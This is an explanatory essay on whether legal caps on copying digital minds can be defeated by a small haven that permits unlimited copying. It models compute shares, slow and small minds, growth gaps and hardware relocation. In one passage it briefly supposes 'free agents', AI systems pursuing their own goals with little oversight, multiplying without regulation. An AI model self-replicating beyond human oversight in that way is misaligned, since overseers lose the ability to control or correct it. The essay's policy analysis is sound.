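# Why a small leak can defeat a cap on copying digital minds

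## The cap, the haven and the origin of the argument

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It may be an emulated human brain, meaning a computer model detailed enough to respond as the original person would, or an artificial intelligence that is a subject with interests of its own. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI qualifies. If digital minds ever exist, whoever holds the file for one can run it on as many machines as they can pay for, and the digital population could grow far faster than any human population has. Some philosophers have therefore suggested that governments limit copying. An objection to such limits has been around since the 1990s. In its most extreme form, the objection is that a limit covering most of the world fails because most of the minds end up in the one place that allows unlimited copying, however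 small that place is.

### Minds that are files

Definitions of digital minds vary a little. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, include any computer system capable of subjective experience, but they asked the 67 researchers and forecasters in their survey to consider only systems that could benefit or suffer roughly as much as a human can. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that they will exist by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that people who already take the idea seriously were probably overrepresented, but AI researchers in a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues also gave a 50% chance by 2050.

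The respondents expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system rather than a simulated brain, and the state of brain mapping supports that expectation. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It is the largest brain map so far, with over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many, and modelling it "remains out of reach". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a likely wait of a few decades. Which sort of mind comes first makes little difference to the argument about caps, since both run on computers and can be copied like any other program.

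The economist Robin Hanson described the copying process early on, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he calls an emulated person an "upload". A machine reads the state of one upload's brain and writes it into a second artificial brain, leaving the original unchanged. The two minds are identical for an instant, and then their experiences diverge. The copy needs no childhood or training, so a copy of a contract lawyer can start work as a contract lawyer at once.

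Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, write that exact reproduction is quick and easy "provided computer hardware is available". A stored file does not think, earn, vote or suffer unless it is running, so in what follows a copy means a separately running instance of a digital mind. Holden Karnofsky makes the same point about hardware and other costs in *The Duplicator*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, using a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that duplicates whoever steps inside. The machine produces an adult, whereas a biological clone starts as a baby and takes years to grow up, but Karnofsky still assumes that each copy has a noticeable production cost. For digital people, the cost continues after the copying. In the scenario sketched in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, they exist only as long as the owner of a server runs them, they pay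 for their server time, and anyone who wants to copy themselves has to buy a long contract for the copy.

So the growth of a digital population is limited by hardware and the money to buy and power it, rather than by birth and upbringing, which set the pace of human population growth. Compute is the hardware capacity available to run digital minds. A model can use arbitrary units for it, but data on real chips usually come in H100-equivalents, multiples of the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI processor. Caviola and Saad's respondents called compute a "presumptive bottleneck" and offered a rough conversion. If one mind needs about 10^15 operations per second, a common guess for the human brain and the figure Hanson used in 1994, then a trillion minds need 10^27. At that rate, hardware that performs 10^21 operations per second can run at most a million minds, and running another million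 requires building or buying as much hardware again, or finding a way to run each mind on less.

The limit on the number of copies can still be high on the first day. Respondents pointed out that whoever trains the first digital mind will own a great deal of hardware, and can switch it from training to running copies. They also said that energy, capital and lack of demand might slow copying. Hanson's summary was that uploads could multiply as fast as factories could make brains and bodies for them, if someone found the funds.

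### Why anyone would cap copies

The case for a limit begins with wages. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people keep making digital minds until the last one earns only what it costs to run, pay falls towards the running cost of a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. A universal basic income would not support humans for long, because every new copy could claim it and the budget would run out. The side that could afford the most voting clones would win elections. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also worry that firms and states that make minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathies and may create minds whose lives go badly. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to answer people who find limits on reproduction illiberal. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, human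 societies would surely restrict that too, perhaps by requiring a bond for each child's upkeep or by issuing permits under a quota.

Some of these problems can be remedied without limiting the number of copies. A law could make the creator of a copy share one vote with it, which would remove the electoral motive for copying. Hanson would rather tax copies than forbid them, and give the proceeds to people who lose by the change, because he expects total wealth to rise even as wages fall. But the direct remedy is a cap, which is a legal limit on how many copies may run at once or on how fast that number may grow, and the objection is to this remedy.

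### One bloc and one haven

Suppose most governments adopt a cap. The jurisdictions that adopt and enforce it form the covered bloc, and a jurisdiction that allows unlimited copying is a haven. If the haven has a share s of the world's compute, the cap's coverage is the remaining share, 1 − s. For example, if the haven has 2% of the world's compute, coverage is 98%.

Coverage in this sense depends on whose rules bind what runs on a chip, not on who owns the chip, and it has little to do with how many countries sign. A treaty among only the few countries that host most of the data centres might cover nearly everything, while one with 190 signatories covers very little if those few stay out. A government that signs but doesn't enforce the cap adds nothing to coverage. "Unlimited" means that the haven's law sets no limit, although its hardware still does.

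Leakage is copying beyond the cap's reach, whether abroad or in secret inside the bloc. In reality, there might be many small havens. Treating them as one place ignores their dealings with each other but keeps what the objection depends on, which is how much compute lies outside the cap and what happens to it.

### Hanson: a ban only delays

Hanson's essay appeared in the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* in 1994. He expected voters to react badly to wage competition from "machine-people with strange values", and he thought politicians might respond by forbidding uploading or restricting copying. He argued that without world government or strong multilateral agreements, some country would eventually develop uploads, "and the transition would just have been delayed". Even a world government might miss covert uploading and copying, which people might hide with cryptography.

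Hanson makes the claim in two sentences of a long essay and does not set out its steps. The steps below are a rough reconstruction from the rest of what he wrote.

1. Uploads can earn wages, so somebody will want to pay for copies.
2. Copies need no upbringing, so their number can rise as fast as factories and funds allow.
3. Without a world government or strong agreements, at least one country will permit what the others forbid.
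4. Once uploads multiply in that country, the rest of the world goes through the transition as well.

Hanson argues for steps 1 and 2 at length. Step 3 is a guess about politics, though not a wild one. The conclusion depends on step 4, and he says almost nothing in its defence beyond an account of competition inside a single economy. In that account, a few uploads willing to work for low wages and keep copying themselves could lower the wage in a whole trade, and lineages reluctant to copy themselves would end up with less of the wealth and fewer of the people. Both groups sell their labour in the same market and buy hardware from the same factories. Hanson does not consider what would happen if a covered bloc refused to buy the haven's services or sell it chips.

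He also makes a point that weakens the simplest version of the objection. Uploads who "go wild in copying" just because they like having copies around would gain in numbers for a while but lose out in the long run, because such copies are a poor investment. By the same reasoning, a haven where copying is legal will keep growing only if its copies earn enough to pay for themselves.

A ban on uploading and a cap on copying also fail in different ways. The ban fails when one laboratory somewhere succeeds. A cap presupposes that the technology already exists, so a haven needs only a file, not a research programme. Files leak easily, and Hanson warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies. But the pirates would need enough hardware to run those millions, and hardware can't be sent over a network. A cap may therefore be easier to break than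 a ban on the technology, but much harder to break on a scale that matters.

Hanson thought delaying uploading could do harm. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held uploading back, so a late transition would be more abrupt and give the first few uploads a bigger head start over everyone else. Caviola and Saad's respondents similarly worried that a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 might let unused capability build up and then be released all at once.

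### Bostrom: only a singleton

Ten years after Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used an evolutionary argument to reach a broader conclusion. His essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) asks whether competition among future minds would preserve what people value in life, and warns that it might not. Part of its argument bears on caps.

1. Where minds reproduce and differ from one another, the ones that turn resources into more of themselves come to predominate, whether or not their lives contain anything worth having.
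2. A local power can restrain its own population, but restraint costs it growth.
3. Powers that do not restrain theirs outperform it.
4. So only an agency with no rivals could control the outcome.

Bostrom calls such an agency a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to effectively control the main features of its domain. A world government is one example. A dictatorship or an unstoppable superintelligent machine could be another. With that much control, a singleton could deliberately change which traits lead to more descendants, whereas a local power can only put its own people at a disadvantage.

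Part of the conclusion is true by definition. If "singleton" means an agency with effective control, then a singleton could control the outcome, and a world government that could not find hidden data centres would presumably not be one. The substantive claim is that nothing less than a singleton could control the outcome. The word "outperform" is ambiguous here, because a population can lose out by shrinking as a share of the whole or by disappearing, and Bostrom distinguishes the two senses.

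Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not allow even small exceptions. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach. But the same note describes how a partial coalition could become a singleton. A moral code might tell its followers to favour one another, and if a "sufficient number" of agents adopted it and could monitor compliance, the rest might find it in their own interest to join. Bostrom does not say how many would be sufficient.

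It matters whether a cap needs a singleton because, as Bostrom acknowledges, a singleton would remove some protections against bad government. If a single state adopts a ruinous system, other states can overtake it, its people can leave, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. Under a bad singleton, none of this happens. The competition that defeats a lone government's cap also protects the world from that government's mistakes, so a cap that could work at 95% coverage would be a much less dangerous goal than one that had to cover every computer on Earth.

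Later writers have mostly repeated the worry in milder terms. Bostrom and Shulman say it would be undesirable for the most ethically concerned countries or companies to unilaterally adopt rules so burdensome that they lose the lead, and they prefer multilateral action. They also say that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers, though they concede that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. When Caviola and Saad asked about the moratorium, they told respondents to set aside feasibility and enforcement, and only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it a bad idea. Even so, respondents raised the same two concerns Hanson had raised 31 years earlier, that some countries might carry on unchecked and that research might go underground.

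### What the argument leaves open

Neither Hanson nor Bostrom gives a growth rate. Hanson's phrase "as fast as factories could generate new upload brains" sets only an upper limit, which depends on the factories. Bostrom's third step requires only that the unrestrained power do better, and a haven would meet that condition whether it outgrew the bloc by a tenth of a percent a year or doubled every month.

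Neither Hanson nor Bostrom says how long a cap would hold. Hanson's phrase "just have been delayed" makes the delay sound trivial, but most people who want a cap would be satisfied if it held for two centuries. They would have little reason to negotiate one that held for only eighteen months. Hanson also asks for "strong" agreements without saying how much they must cover, while Bostrom asks for complete coverage.

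If a haven has 2% of the world's compute, what share of the world's digital minds would it hold on the day the cap took effect, given that the cap keeps much of the bloc's hardware from running any? Would the haven grow faster than the bloc once it had to pay for its chips, and perhaps buy them from the countries whose rule it was undercutting? If it did, how many years would it take to hold the majority of digital minds, and could its growth last that long? How much of the world's compute, or of the supply of new chips, would a cap have to cover to keep the haven small?

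## From a share of compute to a share of minds

A haven with 2% of the world's compute can hold a quarter of the world's digital minds on the day the cap takes effect, and most of them under a stricter cap. The cap keeps most of the bloc's hardware from running minds but doesn't restrict the haven's, so the haven's share of minds is much larger than its share of compute. This follows from simple arithmetic, though neither Hanson nor Bostrom worked it out.

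### The haven's share on the first day

This example assumes for now that every mind needs the same amount of compute, and that the world's hardware could run 1,000 minds if it did nothing else. A haven with 2% of that hardware could run 20 minds, so it runs 16 if it uses 80% of its compute for them. The bloc has the other 98% and could run 980, but a cap limits it to using 5% of its compute for minds, which is enough for 49. The world then has 65 digital minds, about 25% of them in the haven. These inputs are illustrative, since no government has proposed a figure.

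In general, let s be the haven's share of world compute, h the fraction of its compute that runs minds, and u the fraction that the cap permits in the bloc. The haven's population is proportional to s·h and the bloc's to (1 − s)·u, so the haven's share of all digital minds is

P = s·h / (s·h + (1 − s)·u)

The total amount of compute cancels out, and so does the compute per mind, which means that the answer is the same for a thousand minds or a trillion. The haven holds exactly half when s·h equals (1 − s)·u. Solving for s gives the share of compute at which that happens:

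s = u / (u + h)

If the cap permits 1% and the haven uses all of its own hardware, the threshold is 0.01/1.01, or just under 1% of world compute. If the cap permits 5% and the haven uses 80%, the threshold is 5.9%.

The ratio of h to u drives the result. In the example with 65 minds, the ratio is 16, so on average a chip in the haven supports 16 times as many minds as a chip in the bloc. The table keeps the haven at 2% of compute and 80% use, and changes only the cap.

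| Permitted fraction (u) | Minds in the world (room for 1,000) | Haven's share of minds | Compute share at which a haven holds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no restraint) | 800 | 2% | 50% |
| 20% | 212 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 65 | 25% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 26 | 62% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 17 | 94% | 0.12% |

The tighter the cap, the smaller the leak that defeats it, in the sense that the cap no longer governs the typical digital mind. A tight cap can still limit the total number of minds. The haven runs the same 16 minds in every row, but tightening the cap from 80% to 1% removes 97% of the world's digital minds. Anyone who wanted fewer of them would call that a success. It looks like a failure to someone who wanted most digital minds to live under decent laws, or who worries about the political weight of a population that answers to one small government.

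A cap set at a fixed number of minds also becomes stricter as hardware accumulates. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) sketches a moderate scenario in which world compute grows about 53-fold between 2030 and 2050. If the bloc's share of compute and the compute per mind stayed the same, a number of minds that filled 5% of the bloc's hardware in 2030 would fill about 0.1% in 2050.

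The 80% figure for the haven is the weakest input. Shiller thinks digital minds could use anywhere from 0.001% to 10% of the world's peak computing capacity, most likely 0.001% to 0.1%. Much hardware will sit idle, and much of the rest will run software that isn't a plausible candidate for a mind. Shiller expects people's interest in having digital minds around, rather than compute, to limit their number. If owners everywhere want to use only 0.1% of their machines this way, a 5% cap has no effect, and a haven with 2% of compute has 2% of the minds. The cap would have to be about 0.006% to produce the 16-fold ratio.

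On the other hand, Shiller's guesses are about the whole world, and an unregulated haven might be unusual. The report includes a category for "free agents", AI systems that pursue their own goals with little oversight. Shiller expects few of them, because few people have a reason to build them, but notes that without regulation some might reproduce and become very numerous. The estimates leave out this possibility, which is most likely in a haven.

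### Slow minds

The formula assumes that each mind gets the same compute. But a haven can give each mind less compute by running it slowly, and so fit more minds on the chips it already has.

A mind that runs at a tenth of normal speed needs roughly a tenth of the compute, so the haven with room for 16 full-speed minds could run 160 slow ones. With the bloc running 49, the haven would then have 77% of the world's digital minds. But each slow mind experiences only about five weeks in a calendar year. In that time, the haven's minds together live through 16 subjective years, meaning years as the minds themselves experience them, while the bloc's live through 49. The haven's share of subjective years is still 25%. Slowing its minds to a quarter of normal speed would be enough to give the haven a majority of minds.

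The cost of memory limits how much money can be saved by slowing down emulated minds. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) illustrates this with two emulated people. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing hardware but the same amount of memory, because the contents of her brain take up the same space at any speed. As long as computing is the main expense, halving the speed nearly halves the bill. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves almost nothing.

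Hanson had given a reason to expect a wide proportional range in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Brains do many things in parallel with cells far slower than electronic circuits, so an emulation could run faster by using more hardware, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each further 1% of speed would add more than 1% to the cost, and at some maximum speed the extra cost would become infinite. Shulman and Bostrom also say, citing Hanson, that doubling the speed takes close to double the hardware. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of emulated people, Hanson puts the proportional range at a factor of at least a million above human speed and a million below it.

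The lower limit on speed matters more for a haven that wants to run as many minds as possible. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson uses Grace's figures to estimate the speed at which storing a mind costs as much as running it. His middle estimate is one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. Even at a millionth, the least favourable estimate, the hardware for one full-speed mind could store and run about half a million slow ones. At the middle estimate it could support five billion, but each would take over 300 years to experience one second.

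A mind run very slowly is hard to tell from a file in storage, which does not count as a copy. A law that counts running minds would need to set a minimum speed, or a period within which a mind must do some thinking to count as running. The same problem comes up at ordinary speeds. An operator can run ten minds in turn on one machine, giving each a tenth of the day. An inspector would then find one mind running at any given moment but ten in the month's logs.

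Language models follow the proportional rule less closely than Hanson's emulations. *Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price per token (a word or piece of a word) for about 2.5 times the speed. An hour of output therefore cost 15 times as much, rather than the 2.5 times a proportional rule would give. Prices can differ from costs, and Anthropic began with a half-price offer, but *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a physical reason for a premium. Splitting a model across more chips speeds up the arithmetic, but the chips have to exchange results at every step, and the waiting eventually outweighs the gain. In Erdil's calculations for H100 chips, Llama 3.1 405B could not exceed about 122 tokens a second at any price, only twice the speed that would best suit paying customers.

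A haven that slows its minds down from a premium speed therefore gains more minds than the proportional rule predicts. At the launch prices, the money that ran one fast instance could run 15 at standard speed, which together would produce six times as much text. If text output is a fair proxy for experience, slowing down would raise the haven's share of subjective years as well as its share of minds.

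But memory runs short much sooner for a language model than for Hanson's slow emulations. A model keeps a working record of the conversation so far and rereads it for each new token. Erdil puts that record at 36 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens with Mistral Large 2, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. One chip can therefore hold at most two of these records at once, however slowly the conversations run, even if it stores none of the model itself. An operator who wanted thousands of very slow minds would have to keep moving the records to cheaper storage and back.

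The philosopher Anders Sandberg described the trade-off between speed and number in a message to the Extropy-chat mailing list in April 2013. In *Digital identity* (2013), Sandberg supposes that compute grows as exp(kt) and the number of uploads as exp(lt), where t is time and k and l are constant growth rates. The average speed then changes as exp[(k − l)t], so the number of uploads can grow faster than compute only if the average upload slows down. If compute doubles every year while the population doubles every six months, the average speed halves every year, and after five years there are 1,024 times as many minds running at a thirty-second of the original speed.

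Sandberg did not predict that the number of uploads would grow as fast as compute. If each extra upload brings a constant benefit, people start adding uploads as fast as they can once the cost falls below that benefit. The population then grows roughly in step with compute. If the benefit falls as uploads become more common, their number grows more slowly and the average upload runs faster. Sandberg recalled that earlier work pointed to population growth as the main tendency, but said he should check.

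A haven that sells labour has little reason to slow its workers down. Ten minds at a tenth of the speed cost about as much as one at full speed and do no more work. Customers also pay extra for speed. Erdil has to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its delivery speed to match the market data. Running minds slowly becomes attractive when each mind receives something regardless of speed, such as a vote or a stipend. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly for this sort of reason. Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him, but it would require intrusive monitoring. Retirement is a more innocent source of slow minds. Hanson expects emulated workers to become uncompetitive after a few subjective centuries and retire at low speed, because slow retirement is very cheap. A haven that let everyone retire and never deleted anyone could end up with a huge population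 that used hardly any compute.

### Small minds

A haven can also run simpler minds, which need less compute at full speed. By Shiller's benchmarks, the parts of a human brain that matter for thinking might need only a tenth of the whole brain's 10^15 operations per second, and running the small language model Llama-2 7B at 100 tokens a second takes about 1.4 × 10^12. If the bloc ran minds that each needed as much compute as a whole brain, and the haven ran minds that needed only as much as the small model, the haven's 16 places would hold over 11,000 minds and its share would be 99.6%. That is an extreme case, but minds that needed a tenth of the compute would still raise the haven's share from 25% to 77%.

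Unlike slow minds, small minds live through a full subjective year every calendar year, so they raise the haven's share of subjective years as well as its headcount.

Whether a very small mind should count at all is a harder question. Caviola and Saad's survey sets it aside by using a human-level threshold, but a law with the same threshold would encourage people to build minds just below it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get larger, a given budget produces the most welfare in "vast numbers of tiny minds", and if it grows faster, in a few giant ones. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human size turned out to be best. Nobody knows how welfare changes with size, so a haven full of tiny minds could hold most of the world's digital welfare or hardly any.

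Shiller tries a rough correction, multiplying the number of minds by the hours they are active and by a "mindedness" score based on five traits, including stable goals and the ability to learn. A virtual friend scores 0.87 but runs only six hours a week, while a free agent scores 0.54 but runs continuously, so one free agent counts for about 17 virtual friends. The scores are guesses, but the example shows that headcount can also mislead in the bloc's favour. If the bloc's register listed every virtual friend, including those switched off, the bloc's population would look much larger than the number running at any moment.

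The number of minds also depends on what counts as one mind. As Shiller points out, one model on one cluster of chips might provide conversations for a hundred virtual friends. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats as an open problem whether a language model's mind spans many conversations and data centres, or even lasts through one conversation. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, adds that someone who copies an agent can copy the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) alone, or the instructions and conversation as well. This uncertainty doesn't affect the haven's share of minds if both sides run the same kinds of system in the same way, but it does affect a legal limit, because an owner with a hundred conversations and a quota of one mind will argue that they are all the same mind.

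### Heads, years or compute

A cap could limit the number of minds running at once, the subjective years they live through in each calendar year, or the compute that runs them. The table shows what happens when the haven with 2% of compute and a 25% share makes its minds slower or smaller. It also shows how an owner in the bloc could get round each kind of cap.

| Basis | Haven's share, minds at a tenth of the speed | Haven's share, minds a tenth of the size | How an owner gets round the cap |
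|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 77% | 77% | Run the permitted minds faster, or make them larger |
| Subjective years | 25% | 77% | Make minds larger, or spread the same years over many slow minds |
| Compute | 25% | 25% | Run more minds that are slower or smaller |

Compute is the hardest of the three for a haven to inflate, but a cap on compute is the easiest to evade for anyone who wants more minds, because ten slow or ten small minds fit into the allowance for one. A cap on subjective years prevents this for small minds but not for slow ones. A cap on headcount prevents both, since every mind counts as one whatever its speed or size, but it does little to protect wages, because an owner with one permitted worker can run it at ten times the speed and get ten workers' labour.

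So the right basis for a cap depends on its purpose. Headcount suits a cap meant to stop people winning elections with copies, unless the law weights votes by speed. Compute is a better guide to how much labour digital minds can supply. For welfare, Bostrom and Shulman propose that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, and that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. That favours counting subjective years, at least among minds of the same kind. A mixed rule could also work, in which the law counts the compute each mind uses, but never counts a mind as using less than half the compute of a full-speed, human-sized one. Slowing and shrinking minds could then at most double the number that fit within a given allowance.

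A cap on compute is easier to enforce than a cap on minds. Shiller notes that counting operations avoids the question of where one mind ends and another begins. Someone still has to estimate how busy the hardware is and how much of its work goes to running minds. Counting minds or subjective years requires inspecting what the machines are running. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could do this without breaching privacy, by examining everything, reporting only whether a crime was taking place, and then discarding its memories. The bloc could send such inspectors into its own data centres, but a haven would have no reason to admit them. Outsiders could therefore estimate how much hardware the haven had but would have to guess how many minds were running on it.

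## How a growth gap turns a small share into a majority

A haven with 2% of the world's compute stays at 2% if its hardware grows at the same rate as everyone else's. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with national economies. If the US economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, the US economy will still be eight times as large a century later. To overtake the bloc, the haven has to grow faster, but any difference in growth rates is enough if it lasts long enough.

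Hanson put the objection most bluntly, though without this arithmetic, in answers to Reddit readers reprinted in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*. He expected most places to go slowly, with commissions and small trials, while a few let ems (his term for emulated people) multiply, "perhaps just due to neglect". He said those few could quickly come to dominate the world economy. How quickly depends on their starting share and the growth gap, and the gap usually matters much more.

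### Odds and doublings

The arithmetic is simpler with odds than with percentages. A share's odds are the share divided by the remainder, so a haven with 20% of compute has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and a haven with half has odds of 1.

Suppose the haven's compute grows at a continuous rate g₁ and the bloc's at g₂. Over t years the haven's compute grows by a factor of e^(g₁·t) and the bloc's by e^(g₂·t), where e is about 2.718. Dividing one by the other leaves only the difference between the rates, which is the growth gap Δg. If s is the haven's share at the start, its odds after t years are

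odds(t) = s/(1 − s) × e^(Δg·t)

The haven holds half when the odds reach 1. Finding the date takes a logarithm, which counts how many times one must multiply by a given number to get from 1 to another. The natural logarithm, ln, counts multiplications by e. The haven reaches half after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / Δg

Biologists use this equation to study competing populations. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* derives it for two lines of cancer cells, and *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* applies the same measure to Covid variants in France.

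Counting doublings of the odds is often easier. A haven with 1% of compute starts at odds of 1 to 99, so the odds must double about 6.6 times to become even. If the bloc is growing too, the odds double more slowly than the haven's compute does. For example, if the haven doubles every nine months and the bloc every eighteen, then after eighteen months the haven has grown fourfold and the bloc twofold, and the odds have doubled once.

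### Takeover times

The table gives the time to half of world compute for three relative doubling times.

| Haven's starting share | Relative doublings to half | If the odds double every month | Every nine months | Every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 3 months | 2.4 years | 32 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 7 months | 5.0 years | 66 years |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10 months | 7.5 years | 100 years |
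| 0.01% | 13.3 | 13 months | 10.0 years | 133 years |

If a cap took effect in January 2050, a haven that started with 1% of compute would pass 50% in July 2050, December 2054 or 2116, depending on the column.

The monthly figure comes from Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), which argues that an economy of emulated workers might double in a month, a week or less, compared with about fifteen years for the world economy today. Bostrom suggested a doubling time of days or less for a population of uploads. The nine-month figure is an observed rate from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This rate describes new capacity, but the total stock would approach the same pace if additions kept growing like this. The ten-year figure is illustrative. If the bloc doubled every fifteen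 years, as the world economy does now, the haven would have to double every six to produce this figure.

Hanson's and Epoch AI's figures are growth rates for a whole economy or industry, but the formula uses the difference in growth rates between two places. Compute could double every nine months worldwide with no gap between the haven and the bloc. The nine-month column applies if the haven grows at that pace while the bloc doesn't grow.

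An example from Forethought can serve as a check on the formula. A company owns $1 trillion of physical capital, the rest of the world owns $400 trillion, and the company's capital doubles every month. After nine months the company has $512 trillion. This agrees with the formula, which gives 8.6 doublings for the company to match the rest of the world, assuming the rest of the world adds nothing in that time. Forethought initially estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years, though a later note calls faster doubling more plausible.

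### From compute to minds

The haven needs less time to reach half of the world's digital minds, because the cap gives it a head start. Its odds in minds are its odds in compute multiplied by h/u, the ratio of its used fraction to the bloc's permitted fraction. As long as h and u stay fixed, the time to half of all minds is

t = [ln((1 − s)/s) − ln(h/u)] / Δg

With 80% use in the haven and a 5% cap in the bloc, h/u is 16, which equals four doublings. A haven with 2% of compute therefore needs 5.6 doublings to reach half of world compute but only 1.6 to reach half of all minds. If each doubling takes nine months, the first takes 4.2 years and the second takes 14 months. To reach half of all minds, a haven with 1% of compute needs 2.6 doublings and one with 0.1% needs 6.0. A haven with 10% already has 64% of the minds on the first day.

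The haven stays small for most of the wait. A haven that starts at 0.01% spends half of its 13.3 doublings getting to 1%. In the nine-month column, that takes the first five of its ten years, and the haven would be too small to notice on a chart of world compute during that time. It then grows from 1% to 50% in the next five years, and from 50% to 99% in the five after that.

The odds give much earlier warning, since their logarithm rises in a straight line from the first day. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual-based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* recommends measuring the spread of a gene over two or three years and extrapolating, provided the gene's advantage stays the same as it becomes common. A government could do the same with a haven if it could get an honest count. If the haven's share of minds rose from 1% to 2% in a year, its odds would slightly more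 than double, and at that pace its share would reach half in another five and a half years.

### What a smaller leak buys

Cutting the haven's starting share to a tenth adds only about 3.3 doublings before it reaches a majority, because 2^3.3 is about 10. At nine months per doubling, each tenfold cut delays the majority by two and a half years. Raising coverage from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds about as much time as raising it from 99.9% to 99.99%, although the last few holdouts may be much harder to persuade. Halving the growth gap doubles the time to a majority. For a haven with 0.1% of compute, that adds seven and a half years, as much as making the haven a thousand times smaller.

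The same arithmetic limits how much travel restrictions can slow a pandemic. After the 2009 H1N1 influenza alert, air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40%. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* (Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues, 2011) simulated the outbreak across 220 countries and found that the drop delayed the virus's arrival elsewhere by less than three days on average. A 90% cut would have delayed it by about two weeks. The delay depends on the logarithm of the restriction, because cases in the source country grow exponentially and soon make up for the missing travellers.

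In *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, the growth rate affected the delay more than the number of travellers did. When each case infected 1.5 others, the median delay was 57 days with 400 people leaving the source country a day, 66 days with 100, and 83 days with 10. When each case infected 3.5 others, the delay with 400 travellers a day was 17 days.

The value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. Bajardi and colleagues point out that two weeks would help a country prepare its hospitals and surveillance but would be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Two and a half years might be enough to negotiate with a haven, or to pass laws on voting and wages that make its population matter less. But if the odds double every month, a tenfold improvement in coverage gives people a little over three months, and it's hard to think of a treaty negotiated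 that fast.

### Caps on numbers and caps on growth

So far the haven's hardware has had to outgrow the bloc's. Under some caps it doesn't need to.

A level cap limits how many minds may run at once. Once the bloc reaches that limit, its digital population stops growing, however much hardware it builds, and the gap between the two populations' growth rates equals the haven's growth rate. A growth cap lets the bloc's population rise by a set percentage a year, which narrows the gap by that much. A cap that lets digital minds use a fixed fraction of hardware allows the bloc's population to grow with its compute.

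The next table compares them using the earlier example, in which the haven starts with 2% of compute and 16 minds, and the bloc starts with 49 minds. Hardware doubles every nine months on both sides, so the haven's share of compute stays at 2%.

| Cap in the bloc | Growth gap in minds, per year | Time until the haven holds half of all minds | Haven's share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of hardware | 0 | Never | 25% |
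| Numbers may grow 50% a year | 0.52 | 2.2 years | 81% |
| Numbers may grow 10% a year | 0.83 | 1.4 years | 95% |
| Fixed at 49 minds | 0.92 | 1.2 years | 97% |

A level cap therefore has the problem that Hanson and Bostrom describe even if the haven gains no economic ground. Allowing 10% growth a year hardly helps, because hardware capacity grows much faster. The bloc could keep its share by letting its population grow as fast as the haven's, but then the haven's growth would in effect set the bloc's limit.

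A level cap works better if it freezes the population at its current size instead of cutting it. If the bloc froze its population at 784 minds, the number it could run at 80% use, the haven would start with 2% of the minds and take 4.2 years to reach half.

The level cap still greatly limits the total number of digital minds. After five years, the world in the last row has about 1,700, compared with about 81,000 in a world without a cap.

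### When hardware moves

Perfect coverage on the first day does not settle the matter if hardware can leave. A company whose chips may run only a few minds at home has a reason to ship them to a place where they may run as many as fit, or to build its next data centre there. Suppose that a fraction μ of the bloc's compute moves to the haven each year. The haven gains what the bloc loses, and the new arrivals then grow at the haven's rate. If R stands for the haven's odds in compute, they change at the rate

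dR/dt = (Δg + μ)·R + μ

The last term keeps the odds rising even when the haven has nothing. Starting from R = 0, the haven reaches half of world compute after

t = ln((Δg + 2μ)/μ) / (Δg + μ)

If Δg is 0.7, the haven's compute roughly doubles relative to the bloc's each year. If 1% of the bloc's compute also moves to the haven each year, the haven will have half of the world's compute after 6.0 years. A haven that started with 1% of compute and gained none through relocation would need 6.6 years, so losing 1% a year is slightly worse for the bloc than leaving 1% out at the beginning. With the same 1% annual loss and the 16-fold ratio from the earlier example, the haven would have half of the world's minds after 2.4 years.

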